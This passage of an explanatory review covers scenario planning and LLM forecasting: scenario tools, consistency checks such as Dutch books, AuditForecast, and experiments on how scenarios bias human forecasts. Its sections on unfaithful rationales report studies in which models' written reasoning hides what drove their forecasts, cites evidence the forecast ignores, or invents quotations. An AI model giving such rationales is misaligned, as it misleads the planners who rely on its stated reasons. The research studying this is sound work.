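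Polyscene missed the factory stoppages because its rules require too many events before a stoppage: a disruption, three late deliveries and two draws on the manufacturer's stock. The researchers write that a larger budget could reach this outcome, but in their results Polyscene still found only the same three futures with seven events. A manufacturer using the set would have been prepared for longer shipping routes but not for an idle factory.

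A set of scenarios can meet the formal test for differentiation and still be repetitive. All three Suez stories begin with a surge in demand and include a blocked canal and a manufacturer that orders more parts than it needs. They count as different because Polyscene compares only the final values of the drivers.

For shipping, the researchers had no ready-made classification of events, so they assembled 17 types of action from several publications and decided the conditions and effects themselves. They chose drivers they could later check against traffic data and company announcements. A similar study covered the Panama Canal, where drought reduced traffic from mid-2023. In January 2024, the shipping company Maersk responded by starting to move some cargo across Panama by rail, but Polyscene couldn't produce this response because the researchers hadn't included railways.

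### Changing one assumption

Planners may also want to know which conclusions depend on a particular assumption. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can identify these conclusions in an argument written as formal rules. Its "scenarios" are cases to reason about, not stories about the future. One is a legal dispute between two men, Popov and Hayashi, over a baseball, with 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules. Under one rule, Popov normally had full control of the ball if he testified that he did. Another cancels that rule if his testimony was inconsistent.

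An engine works out which conclusions follow from the rules and marks each as accepted, rejected or undecided. When the user turns an assumption on or off, the engine recalculates the conclusions and shows what would change before the user confirms. For example, turning on an assumption about fairness adds the conclusion that the men should share the proceeds from the ball equally. The engine marks this conclusion as undecided because the arguments for and against it remain unresolved.

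A language model answers questions about the case and translates users' plain-English rules into formal ones. It can't change the case by itself, because the user has to approve every new rule and the engine then recalculates the conclusions. The software also checks that every quotation in the model's answers appears in the source documents. This catches invented quotations but not misinterpretations of real ones.

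The lender's planners could use a similar tool to turn off the assumption that interest rates will stay low and see which conclusions about defaults no longer hold. They would first have to write the rules that connect interest rates to defaults, and any mistake in those rules would carry over into the results. The tool would also list only conclusions, not the sequence of events that makes up a scenario. Bowers and colleagues report no user study, so it is unknown whether people reason better with their tool.

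## Whether the story behind a forecast matches its probability

Scenarios show the lender's planners what could happen, but to decide how much cash to hold, they also need to know how likely it is. They could ask a language model for the probability that defaults will double next year. It might reply, "10%, because unemployment is low and lenders have become stricter." The model may have reached the number without using these reasons, and the reasons may even contradict it. Most readers will still assume that the model worked out the number from the reasons.

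### Where the number and the reasons come from

A typical forecasting system searches the web, weighs what it finds and fills in a form. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used one built on GPT-5.1. Its form has fields for a probability, a brief explanation, up to five reasons on each side and the main uncertainties. The probability comes first, so if the model fills in the fields in order, it writes the number before the explanation, though it may have reasoned beforehand. The instructions for the forecasting agent in *AlphaBet* (2026) put the number last. They tell the model to move away from a base rate (how often similar events have happened) only as far as the evidence justifies, consider scenarios, and then commit to a probability.

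Some systems calculate the number separately from the prose. Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each number it could write. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, averaged all of GPT-4o's possible forecasts in this way. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that it writes the forecast $P_i$, their estimate is

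$$\hat{P} = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i P_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

If the model has a 60% chance of writing "10%" and a 40% chance of writing "20%", the estimate is the weighted average, 14%. The system shows this estimate next to the trends and events that supposedly raised or lowered it, but the formula has no term for any of them, so a reader can't tell how much each one contributed.

Even when a model reasons first, the reasoning may change its forecast little. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied the company Eternis's forecasting models, which answer open questions about future events and state their confidence. When the researchers made the 32-billion-parameter model answer before reasoning, it mostly gave the same answer, with the same confidence, as it did after. Reasoning made its answers only slightly more accurate.

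The researchers also removed news articles from the prompt of the 8-billion-parameter model. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect on the forecast, the written reasoning stayed the same, so a reader couldn't have learned from it that the article mattered. When they inserted made-up material, the reasoning didn't show its influence in only 2.9% of cases.

A model can also cite evidence that its forecast doesn't depend on. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) had models read clinical trial plans and predict outcomes such as whether a trial would stop early. For 37% of the plans, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave exactly the same probability after Shen removed the evidence it had cited. The rest of the plan may have supported the same forecast, so this doesn't prove that the model had ignored the cited passages. Between 16% and 19% of the models' quotations didn't appear in the plans.

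The lender's planners can run a check similar to the tests of explanations for classification decisions. If low unemployment is the decisive factor in the rationale, they can ask for the forecast again in a fresh conversation and tell the model to assume that unemployment has doubled. If the answer is still 10%, unemployment was not decisive.

A tidy rationale is weak evidence that a model used it to reach its probability. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), models had to forecast events from before the end of their training data as if they didn't know what had happened. The models trained to reason at length wrote the cleanest reasoning, but their forecasts showed the largest gap between pretended and real ignorance. This suggests that they had learned to justify their predictions rather than derive them.

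### Four likely steps make an unlikely story

Suppose the model's rationale is a story in four steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| The central bank raises interest rates | 80% | 80% |
| Employers cut jobs | 80% | 64% |
| Many borrowers miss repayments | 80% | 51% |
| Defaults double | 80% | 41% |

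The last column multiplies the probabilities together:

$$P(A, B, C, D) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B)\,P(D \mid A, B, C) = 0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

Every step sounds probable, but the whole story probably won't happen. With eight such steps, its probability would be 17%. Adding a detail can't make a story more probable, although people often find detailed stories more believable.

A story's ending is at least as likely as the whole story. Defaults could also double after a cyberattack or a fall in house prices, so if this story has a probability of 41%, the probability that defaults double must be at least that high. A forecast of 10% is therefore inconsistent with the story's probability. To fit the forecast, at least one step in the story must be less likely. For example, if the chance of a rise in interest rates is 20% and the other three steps stay at 80%, the story's probability is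 about 10%.

An editor can find such contradictions by estimating the probability of each step in the story and multiplying the estimates. Each estimate must assume that the earlier steps have happened. Job cuts might be 30% likely in general but 80% likely after a rise in interest rates, and using the 30% figure would make the story look less likely than it is.

### Forecasts that contradict one another

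Other checks compare several forecasts and don't require anyone to wait for the outcome. Here is how a model's forecasts for the lender could fail them:

| Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Defaults double: 10%. Defaults don't double: 80% |
| Scenarios of which exactly one must happen add up to 100% | The four combinations of high or low interest rates and high or low unemployment: 30%, 35%, 25% and 30% |
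| A narrower event is no likelier than a broader one | Defaults at least double: 10%. Defaults at least triple: 12% |
| Two events together are no likelier than either one alone | High interest rates: 40%. High unemployment: 30%. Both: 35% |

The second rule applies only if the scenarios cover every possibility. Many planning exercises leave some futures out, and the probabilities of their scenarios should then add up to 100% or less, if no two scenarios can happen together.

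Yuan and colleagues measured how badly GPT-5.1 with web search breaks such rules. They took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions about future events, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write related ones: the opposite of each event, narrower and broader versions, and, where possible, a full set of alternatives. GPT-5.1 forecast every question separately. For an event and its opposite, the average squared difference between the sum and 1 was 0.047, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. For full sets of alternatives it was 0.224, or about 47 points. (Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the usual gap may be smaller.)

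In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's result that a set of probabilities contains a contradiction exactly when some set of bets at those odds guarantees a profit. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*. The models forecast how far a stock would move the next day, answering each question in a separate session. In one case, the probability was 40.00% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise, and 81.67% for either of the two, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who stakes a third of a unit on each of the first two and a third against the combination is certain to gain 0.011 units.

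This profit also measures how far the forecasts are from being consistent, because it equals the largest correction needed to reach the nearest consistent set. The average was a negligible 0.2 percentage points for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, but 19.9 points for the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2, which is too large for a planner to ignore.

The models differed much less in accuracy. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. All 15 models scored between 0.197 and 0.216, and the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%,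 whose forecasts are perfectly consistent but inaccurate.

In further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, questions that combined two stocks or several days produced more contradictions. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, even "I had coffee this morning, by the way", also increased contradictions, in some cases about tenfold. Random variation explains little of this, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. Asking all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt removed almost all the contradictions.

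Planners who ask for four scenarios and their probabilities in a single prompt will probably get numbers that add up correctly, but this may show only that the model can do the addition. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats consistency within one chat as a weaker requirement than consistency across separate questions, so asking about each scenario in a new conversation is a harder test.

Correcting a contradiction is harder than finding it. Yuan and colleagues describe a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Setting both probabilities to 45% removes the contradiction but makes the first forecast worse if 40% was right. On the ForecastBench questions, moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. The researchers then trained a smaller model, from the Qwen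 family, to revise each forecast after reading the probabilities and rationales for all the related questions. This improved the score by 9.3% and reduced contradictions by 82 to 90%. Without the rationales, the score improved by only 2.7%.

The rationales evidently contained useful information that the probabilities didn't, whether or not they had produced those probabilities. But the Qwen model gives only a revised probability. A planner who kept GPT-5.1's rationale next to it would again have a story that didn't produce the forecast.

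### Replacing the story with arithmetic

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, describe a system that makes the route from evidence to number explicit. They complain that forecasting agents usually collect evidence, discuss it in prose and attach a probability at the end. Their system, AuditForecast, makes a language model work in three stages:

1. The model chooses a quantitative method for a base probability, looks up the data the method requires and runs the calculation as code. For a stock, it might calculate the chance of reaching a certain price from how much the price usually varies.
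2. The model looks for relevant developments that the calculation leaves out. It drops any that the base probability already reflects, and merges or drops those that share a cause, so that it doesn't count the same thing twice.
3. The model gives each remaining factor a multiplier, above 1 if the factor makes the event likelier and below 1 if it makes it less likely. The system then combines them by a fixed formula.

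The multipliers apply to the *odds*, the probability of the event divided by the probability that it won't happen. If $p_0$ is the base probability and $LR_i$ is the multiplier for factor $i$, then

$$o = \frac{p_0}{1 - p_0} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots \times LR_n, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1 + o}$$

Suppose past data give a 10% chance that defaults will double, so the odds are 1/9. The model assigns a multiplier of 2 to a wave of planned job cuts and 0.75 to a new government scheme for struggling borrowers. The odds become 1/9 × 2 × 0.75 = 1/6, and the forecast is 14%. A planner who thinks the multiplier for the job cuts should be only 1.5 can use that instead and get 11%. With an ordinary rationale, she could not calculate how much her disagreement changes the forecast.

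The formula guarantees that the listed factors produce the final number, but the multipliers are still the model's judgements. Its explanation for a multiplier of 2 may be no more faithful than any other rationale.

Cao and colleagues tested AuditForecast on questions that resolved in April and May 2026. They compared it with the same models searching and reasoning in the ordinary way, and with the prices on two prediction markets, where people bet on events. These are the Brier scores:

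| Market | Model | Ordinary search | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | GPT-5.4 | 0.1342 | 0.1494 | 0.1225 |
| Polymarket | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.1387 | 0.1494 | 0.1270 |
| Polymarket | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.1603 | 0.1617 | 0.1420 |
| Kalshi | GPT-5.4 | 0.1028 | 0.1060 | 0.0870 |
| Kalshi | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.1280 | 0.1060 | 0.1074 |
| Kalshi | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.1699 | 0.1166 | 0.1284 |

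AuditForecast beat ordinary search every time, but on Kalshi it beat the market only with GPT-5.4. In a separate comparison on 142 Polymarket questions, AuditForecast was more accurate and cheaper than three "deep research" agents, which read far more widely before answering.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the base probability. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and adding the factors improved this only to 0.0938. Two specialised statistical models did worse, at about 0.124. AuditForecast helps less where no good formula exists. With GPT-5.4, it scored 0.2517 on Polymarket's sports questions, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

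The best test of arithmetic against narrative kept the base probability and the factors but let the model combine them in prose. The Brier score rose from 0.0764 with arithmetic to 0.0815 with prose. This favours arithmetic, but the test covered only 37 events, so the difference could be due to chance.

Cao and colleagues also audited the factors behind GPT-5.4's forecasts of stock prices. A language model reconstructed what had happened between each forecast and its outcome, then used that record to rate the factors. It rated the direction as correct for 73% of them and the size as about right for 66%. GPT-5.4 overstated factors much more often than it understated them, and it missed about 26% of the important factors that it could have found at the time. For example, news of a ceasefire involving Iran drove a broad rise in share prices, but GPT-5.4 included it in only about half of its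 forecasts for 22 April, even though its search summaries often mentioned it.

The judge had access to the outcomes, so it may have marked down some reasonable factors just because events went the other way. Cao and colleagues report no human checks of this kind on stock forecasts. Still, an ordinary rationale would hide an error like the one about the ceasefire. A narrative that mentioned the news would have looked complete, and readers could not have seen that the news had no effect on the number.

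### Imagining success and failure first

Scenarios might also help a model make a forecast. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* with 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. In one prompt, the *premortem*, they told the model to imagine that a year had passed and the event had definitely occurred, and to describe the chain of events that led to it. The model then did the same for a future in which the event had not occurred. In another prompt, they told the model to imagine different scenarios and consider how they affected its prediction.

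The premortem improved the Brier score by 0.008 on average across Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and the other scenario prompt improved it by 0.007. Neither effect was statistically significant. A second experiment added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tested a prompt that combined both approaches. That prompt worsened the score by 0.004, which was also not significant. Asking these models, all from 2024, to imagine both outcomes therefore made little difference to their accuracy.

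Some prompts made the forecasts worse. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability as evidence comes in, worsened the score by 0.030 and produced the most extreme forecasts of any prompt. AuditForecast improved accuracy with the same kind of updating, but it used newer models, gave them current data and used a formula for the final calculation. Together, these results suggest that describing a calculation in a prompt works less well than running the calculation.

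### Judging a forecast by its prose

If planners can't rerun a forecast, they may have only its rationale to go on. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a forecast's rationale indicates its accuracy. They used 55,463 forecasts that people made, with written rationales, in a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o scored each rationale for 60 patterns, such as using statistics from past cases or reducing a complex situation to a simple one. The researchers combined each rationale's 60 scores into one and compared it with the forecast's accuracy.

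For single forecasts, the correlation between the score and accuracy was 0.19, so the score accounted for less than 4% of the variation. The correlation was low partly because of luck, since a well-reasoned forecast of 70% looks bad the three times in ten that the event doesn't happen. Averaging over a season removes much of this luck, and for forecasters who had answered at least ten questions, the correlation rose to 0.51. The score was better at identifying people likely to do badly than at identifying the very best. In a newer set of forecasts, the correlations were nearly as high, at 0.16 and 0.46.

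Among the tournament rationales that people had also rated, the human ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the score. The raters favoured long rationales, but length had almost no relation to accuracy. In the newer data, human ratings were about as informative as the score for judging single forecasts, but not for judging forecasters.

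A planner could use such a score to question the weakest of her colleagues' many forecasts, but not to choose between two that both seem well argued. The score may be less useful for forecasts by language models, because the rationales in this study came from people. A person who never mentions past cases may not have thought of them, but a language model will discuss past cases, opposing reasons and uncertainties whenever its instructions require it. The rationales for its good and bad forecasts may therefore look much the same. A model's track record is easier to collect than a person's, because it can answer hundreds of questions in a day, but those questions must be about events that happened after its training data ended.

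## How scenarios change people's forecasts and plans

Advocates of scenario planning expect scenarios to broaden the range of futures a planner considers before she makes her own forecast or plan. If a lender's planners have been assuming a quiet year, a story in which defaults double should make them consider a bad one and feel less sure of their budget. Many psychologists worry instead that vivid detail makes one future seem more likely than it is. After reading the same story, the planners might start to treat doubled defaults as the probable outcome.

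Researchers have tested both expectations, nearly always with scenarios that people wrote rather than language models.

### Why a detailed future seems likelier

In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), participants read about Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first description cannot be more likely than the second. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

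Some critics think that participants took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Fewer people make the mistake when they are asked how many of 100 such women fit each description. But the critics' reading can't explain the estimates that professional forecasters gave Tversky and Kahneman in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group's estimates were several times as high, although relations could also have been suspended for other reasons. The invasion gave the forecasters a cause for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

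Just imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained how it might have led to a later event, such as suicide. They knew the event was hypothetical but still judged it more likely after explaining it. The effect depends on how easily people can imagine the outcome. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, people who tried to imagine a disease with vague, unfamiliar symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. Fluent prose makes a future easier to imagine, so a well-written scenario could raise people's estimates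 of its probability more than a clumsy one.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his long-running study of expert predictions, found that whole sets of scenarios can inflate probabilities too. In exercises described in his 2005 book, experts considered possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. After breaking broad possibilities into detailed stories, they gave too much probability to too many of them, and the totals came to well over 100%. The exercises affected open-minded experts most, apparently because they could see how each story might come true. These experts considered more futures, as advocates of scenarios hope, but their probabilities got worse.

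### Scenarios next to a model's forecast

Companies often give planners a statistical model's forecast and let them adjust it. *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (Önkal, Sayim and Gönül, 2013) tested how scenarios affect these adjustments. Participants saw past demand for mobile phones and a model's forecast of future demand. Some also read a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario or both, and the rest read no scenario. Participants then made their own forecasts, including a range, first individually and then in groups.

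In the scenario section of *Forecasting* (2020), a large review, Gönül reports that people given only the best-case scenario made larger changes to the model's forecast and were more confident in their own forecasts. People given only the worst-case scenario lowered their forecasts more than any other group.

In the experiment, people who read a single scenario also moved the opposite end of their range towards the model's forecast. Suppose the model forecasts sales of 100 phones, and a planner would otherwise expect between 80 and 120. She might raise the lower end to 90 after reading the best-case scenario, or reduce the upper end to 110 after reading the worst-case one. A single scenario therefore seems to have narrowed people's view by making them discount the outcomes it left out.

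The effect of scenarios on the size of the changes is less certain. *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020), a later presentation, summarises the same experiment as showing that scenarios made people change the model's forecast less. This is hard to reconcile with the review, and neither summary includes figures.

### An experiment in which scenarios made forecasts worse

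Planners seldom read just one scenario, and a contrasting pair might prevent such one-sided effects. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested this in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* with 68 business students finishing a forecasting course in Turkey. The students acted as planners for a phone and tablet maker. For each of six products, they saw a graph of demand over the past 20 weeks. They forecast demand in week 21, stated how likely demand was to fall within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to make. The factory could make 750 units in total.

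One group had only the graphs. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for every product, in either weak or strong wording. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described good reviews and a favourable economy, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part. The weak versions suggested "slightly higher" or "somewhat lower" demand, while the strong ones expressed near certainty.

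The researchers had generated the demand figures by adding random variation to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast for every product was 125. They measured each forecast's distance from that number and calculated how well each production plan would do on average.

| | No scenarios | Weak scenarios | Strong scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Average forecast error (units) | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
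| Average chance of having enough of a product | 44.9% | 42.2% | 42.6% |
| Expected total sales (units) | 665 | 628 | 643 |

The students without scenarios made significantly better forecasts (p = 0.004) and production plans (p = 0.01). The strength of the wording made no significant difference. A commercial forecasting program did better than all three groups, with an average error of 10.7.

No single plan was best, because the two goals conflict. Making 125 of each product gives the highest expected sales, about 705 units, but only an even chance of having enough of each. (Goodwin and colleagues put the maximum at 695.8, but they also report an average above that.) Making 150 of five products and none of the sixth raises the average chance to 76.9% but lowers expected sales to 620.5. Most students' plans were far from the best available compromises, and plans made with scenarios tended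 to be further away. Judged on both goals, a typical plan made without scenarios was better than about half of the plans made with weak scenarios.

The plans were poor partly because about two-thirds of the students without scenarios, and nearly three-quarters of the others, left some of the factory's capacity unused. To isolate the effect of the forecasts, the researchers recalculated every plan as if the student had started from the program's forecast and used the full capacity. After this change, the groups no longer differed significantly. Unused capacity was about equally common in all three groups, so the researchers concluded that the less accurate forecasts had made the plans worse.

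The scenarios seem to have harmed the forecasts by making students pay too much attention to the last week on the graph. Here are the final five weeks for the phone with the supplier dispute:

| Week | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 105 | 137 | 134 | 123 | 99 |

Demand seems to be falling, but the fall is random. People tend to see a pattern in such movements even without scenarios. Across all the students' forecasts, the researchers fitted an equation that, for products with low variation like this one, comes to

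$$\text{forecast} - 125 \approx -2.28 + 1.06\,g + s\,(3.27 + 0.46\,g)$$

Here $g$ is the last week's demand minus the average of all 20 weeks, and $s$ is 1 for students with scenarios and 0 for the others. This phone's average was 121.6, so $g$ is 99 − 121.6 = −22.6. The equation gives a forecast of about 99 without scenarios and 92 with them. Students with only the graph expected next week's demand to be close to last week's, while those with scenarios expected it to keep falling. For a product whose demand had just risen, the same equation gives forecasts that are too high.

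Goodwin and colleagues infer that students focused on the scenario that matched the latest movement and discounted the other. Gönül, Goodwin and Önkal (2020) add, in *Why/when can scenarios be harmful for judgmental demand forecasts*, that the matching scenario gave students a justification for the movement. A student who believed the supplier dispute had caused demand to drop to 99 would expect a further fall. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't record which scenario each student relied on. Students might also have given less attention to the earlier weeks because they had two paragraphs to read. Giving another group irrelevant text of the same length would have helped to separate these explanations.

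The scenarios didn't make students less overconfident either. A student who forecasts 140 and is 80% sure of being within 7 units implies that demand has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 5.5. The true figure was 12.5 for half the products and 25 for the rest. Of the 408 implied estimates, 402 were too low, and the groups didn't differ significantly. The 2020 presentation lists reduced overconfidence among this experiment's findings, but the published analysis doesn't support that.

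The results may not apply to scenarios that contain real news. Demand stayed at an average of 125 whatever the scenarios described, so believing them could only make the students' forecasts worse. If a supplier really had stopped delivering, a forecast of 92 might have been sensible. But planners often can't tell which plausible developments will matter. The students who read the scenarios didn't notice the harm and gave them average ratings between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5 for clarity, realism and usefulness.

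### Opposing scenarios and strong wording

Seeing two opposing scenarios can also distort what people expect within each one. In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues asked people to forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming a particular scenario would come true. Those who had also seen an opposing scenario made more extreme forecasts, higher for the best case and lower for the worst case, and were more confident in them. The opposing scenario should have made no difference, because the size of a recession in one imagined future does not depend on a boom in another.

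The lender's planners may therefore estimate larger losses from a recession after reading about a boom. This could accidentally help people whose ranges are too narrow, because the extra width would come from the contrast between the stories rather than from anything the planners had learned about recessions. One precaution would be to give each scenario to a different group. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal suggest something similar, with separate groups working on the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios before anyone makes a production decision, but they haven't tested it.

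Önkal and her co-authors also studied scenarios that differ in tone, in an experiment they presented in 2020. They showed 118 people past demand and a model's forecast for 18 phones, with a scenario for each phone. The scenarios were optimistic or pessimistic, and worded weakly or strongly. In one strongly worded pessimistic scenario, three competitors had launched new models and a severe downturn was certain to start soon. People gave a forecast, a highest and lowest value, and the probability that demand would be between them. They then formed pairs in which one person had read optimistic scenarios and the other pessimistic ones, and each pair agreed on a joint forecast.

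Both the outlook and the strength of the wording significantly affected people's individual forecasts. In the production experiment, by contrast, strong wording made no significant difference, perhaps because those students always had an opposing scenario too. When the pairs discussed their forecasts, the effect of strong optimism depended on how strong the pessimism was. The presentation doesn't include the sizes of these effects. Every participant had a scenario, so this design can show the effect of tone but not the effect of having a scenario at all.

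Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin probably report the same experiment in a later chapter, *Supporting Judgment in Predictive Analytics* (2023). They conclude from earlier research that scenarios can make people accept a model's forecast more readily but also underestimate how uncertain it is, and they write that their own experiment generally supports this. Accepting the model's forecast helps if the model is better than the people changing it, as the forecasting program was in the production experiment. It does harm if planners also treat the forecast as more certain than it is. The lender could then have a good estimate of defaults but too little cash for a year when defaults exceed it.

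### What forecast accuracy doesn't measure

A company can use scenarios to rehearse its response to a cyberattack without estimating how likely an attack is. A test of forecast accuracy would not measure any benefit from that rehearsal.

*Robust* plans, which do reasonably well in many futures, illustrate the difference. Suppose the lender can choose between two plans, with these profits in millions:

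| Plan | Ordinary year (90% likely) | Defaults double (10% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend freely | 10 | −30 | 6.0 |
| Lend cautiously | 6 | −2 | 5.2 |

Lending freely is more profitable on average. But if a loss of 30 million would bankrupt the lender, or if nobody trusts the 10% figure, lending cautiously is the safer choice.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) describes an experiment in which participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty. They used software that presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but people with scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

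That is evidence of a benefit for anyone who wants a robust plan. It is also compatible with the psychologists' warning, because a planner who dwells on the worst case may overestimate its probability and prepare better for it as a result. Whether this improves her decision depends on how much the preparation costs and how bad the worst case would be.

Choosing a robust plan in an experiment is far from being prepared. Shell's experience in 1973 seems encouraging, but there is no similar company to compare it with. In a 2020 presentation, Önkal and her co-authors point to a less encouraging case. The World Economic Forum's risk reports warned from 2007 of a major pandemic and of how poorly prepared countries were, but many countries were still unprepared when Covid-19 arrived. Önkal and her co-authors argue that scenarios aren't enough unless they lead to forecasts and actions. A stronger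 test of preparedness would compare how quickly organisations with and without scenarios respond to the same shock, and none of these experiments did that.

### Workshops with a language model

There is much less evidence about scenarios written with help from language models. *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) compared four-hour planning workshops at three Taiwanese companies. Ten managers at one company used whiteboards and sticky notes. Twenty-two managers at the other two used an assistant built on Google's Gemini, which helped organise their brainstorming and wrote scenario narratives. After the workshops, the managers filled in questionnaires, and Wu counted the ideas from each workshop.

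| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workshop was an efficient use of time | 3.40 | 4.41 | Managers' average rating |
| The workshop was well structured | 3.60 | 4.64 | Managers' average rating |
| Satisfaction with the insights | 3.80 | 4.27 | Managers' average rating |
| Outside forces that could affect the company | 14 | 25.5 | Average count per workshop |
| Strategic options | 7 | 12.5 | Average count per workshop |
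| Finished scenarios | 3 | 3 | Average count per workshop |

The differences in the ratings were statistically significant, but those in the counts weren't. Wu reports p-values of 0.055 for outside forces and 0.088 for strategic options. Recalculating them from the averages and spreads in the paper gives weaker results, about 0.23 and 0.28. Each comparison is between one workshop and two others, so the difference could easily come from the companies rather than the assistant. A longer list of options also isn't necessarily better.

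Wu also reports that strategic decisions were about half a point better with AI, but this measure too comes from the managers' questionnaires. Nobody followed up on how the decisions turned out. The students in the production experiment also rated their scenarios as useful, but their forecasts were worse than those of students who had no scenarios. We therefore can't conclude from the managers' satisfaction that the assistant improved their plans.

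The managers also described how they made decisions, before and after the workshop. In both kinds of workshop, they reported relying more on intuition and on other people afterwards. Their average score for rational decision-making fell by 0.93 points without AI and by 0.28 with it. Wu concludes that the assistant helped to preserve analytical thinking, but the scores are self-reported, and the companies may have differed in other ways.

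Some people trust the assistant less. For a student thesis, Schaaf ran three scenario workshops with ChatGPT at the consultancy KPMG and reported scepticism about its answers. The thesis also raises the concern that ChatGPT could replace people's creativity as well as support it. That might matter for the results, because writing a scenario may affect people differently from reading one. *Co-Creating the Future with AI* stresses that taking part gives people a sense of ownership, which helps an organisation use the scenarios. Goodwin and his co-authors cite research in which people who wrote their own scenarios became less overconfident. But Tetlock's experts also worked through the stories themselves, and their probabilities became less consistent.

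Language models could also make the problem in the production experiment worse. The students in that experiment had both an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, even if they discounted one. A planner who pastes in the latest sales figures and asks what might happen next could get only one scenario, which explains the most recent fall in sales and extends it into the future. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment, giving some participants generated scenarios and others irrelevant text of the same length, then scoring their forecasts and production plans instead of asking whether the scenarios had helped.
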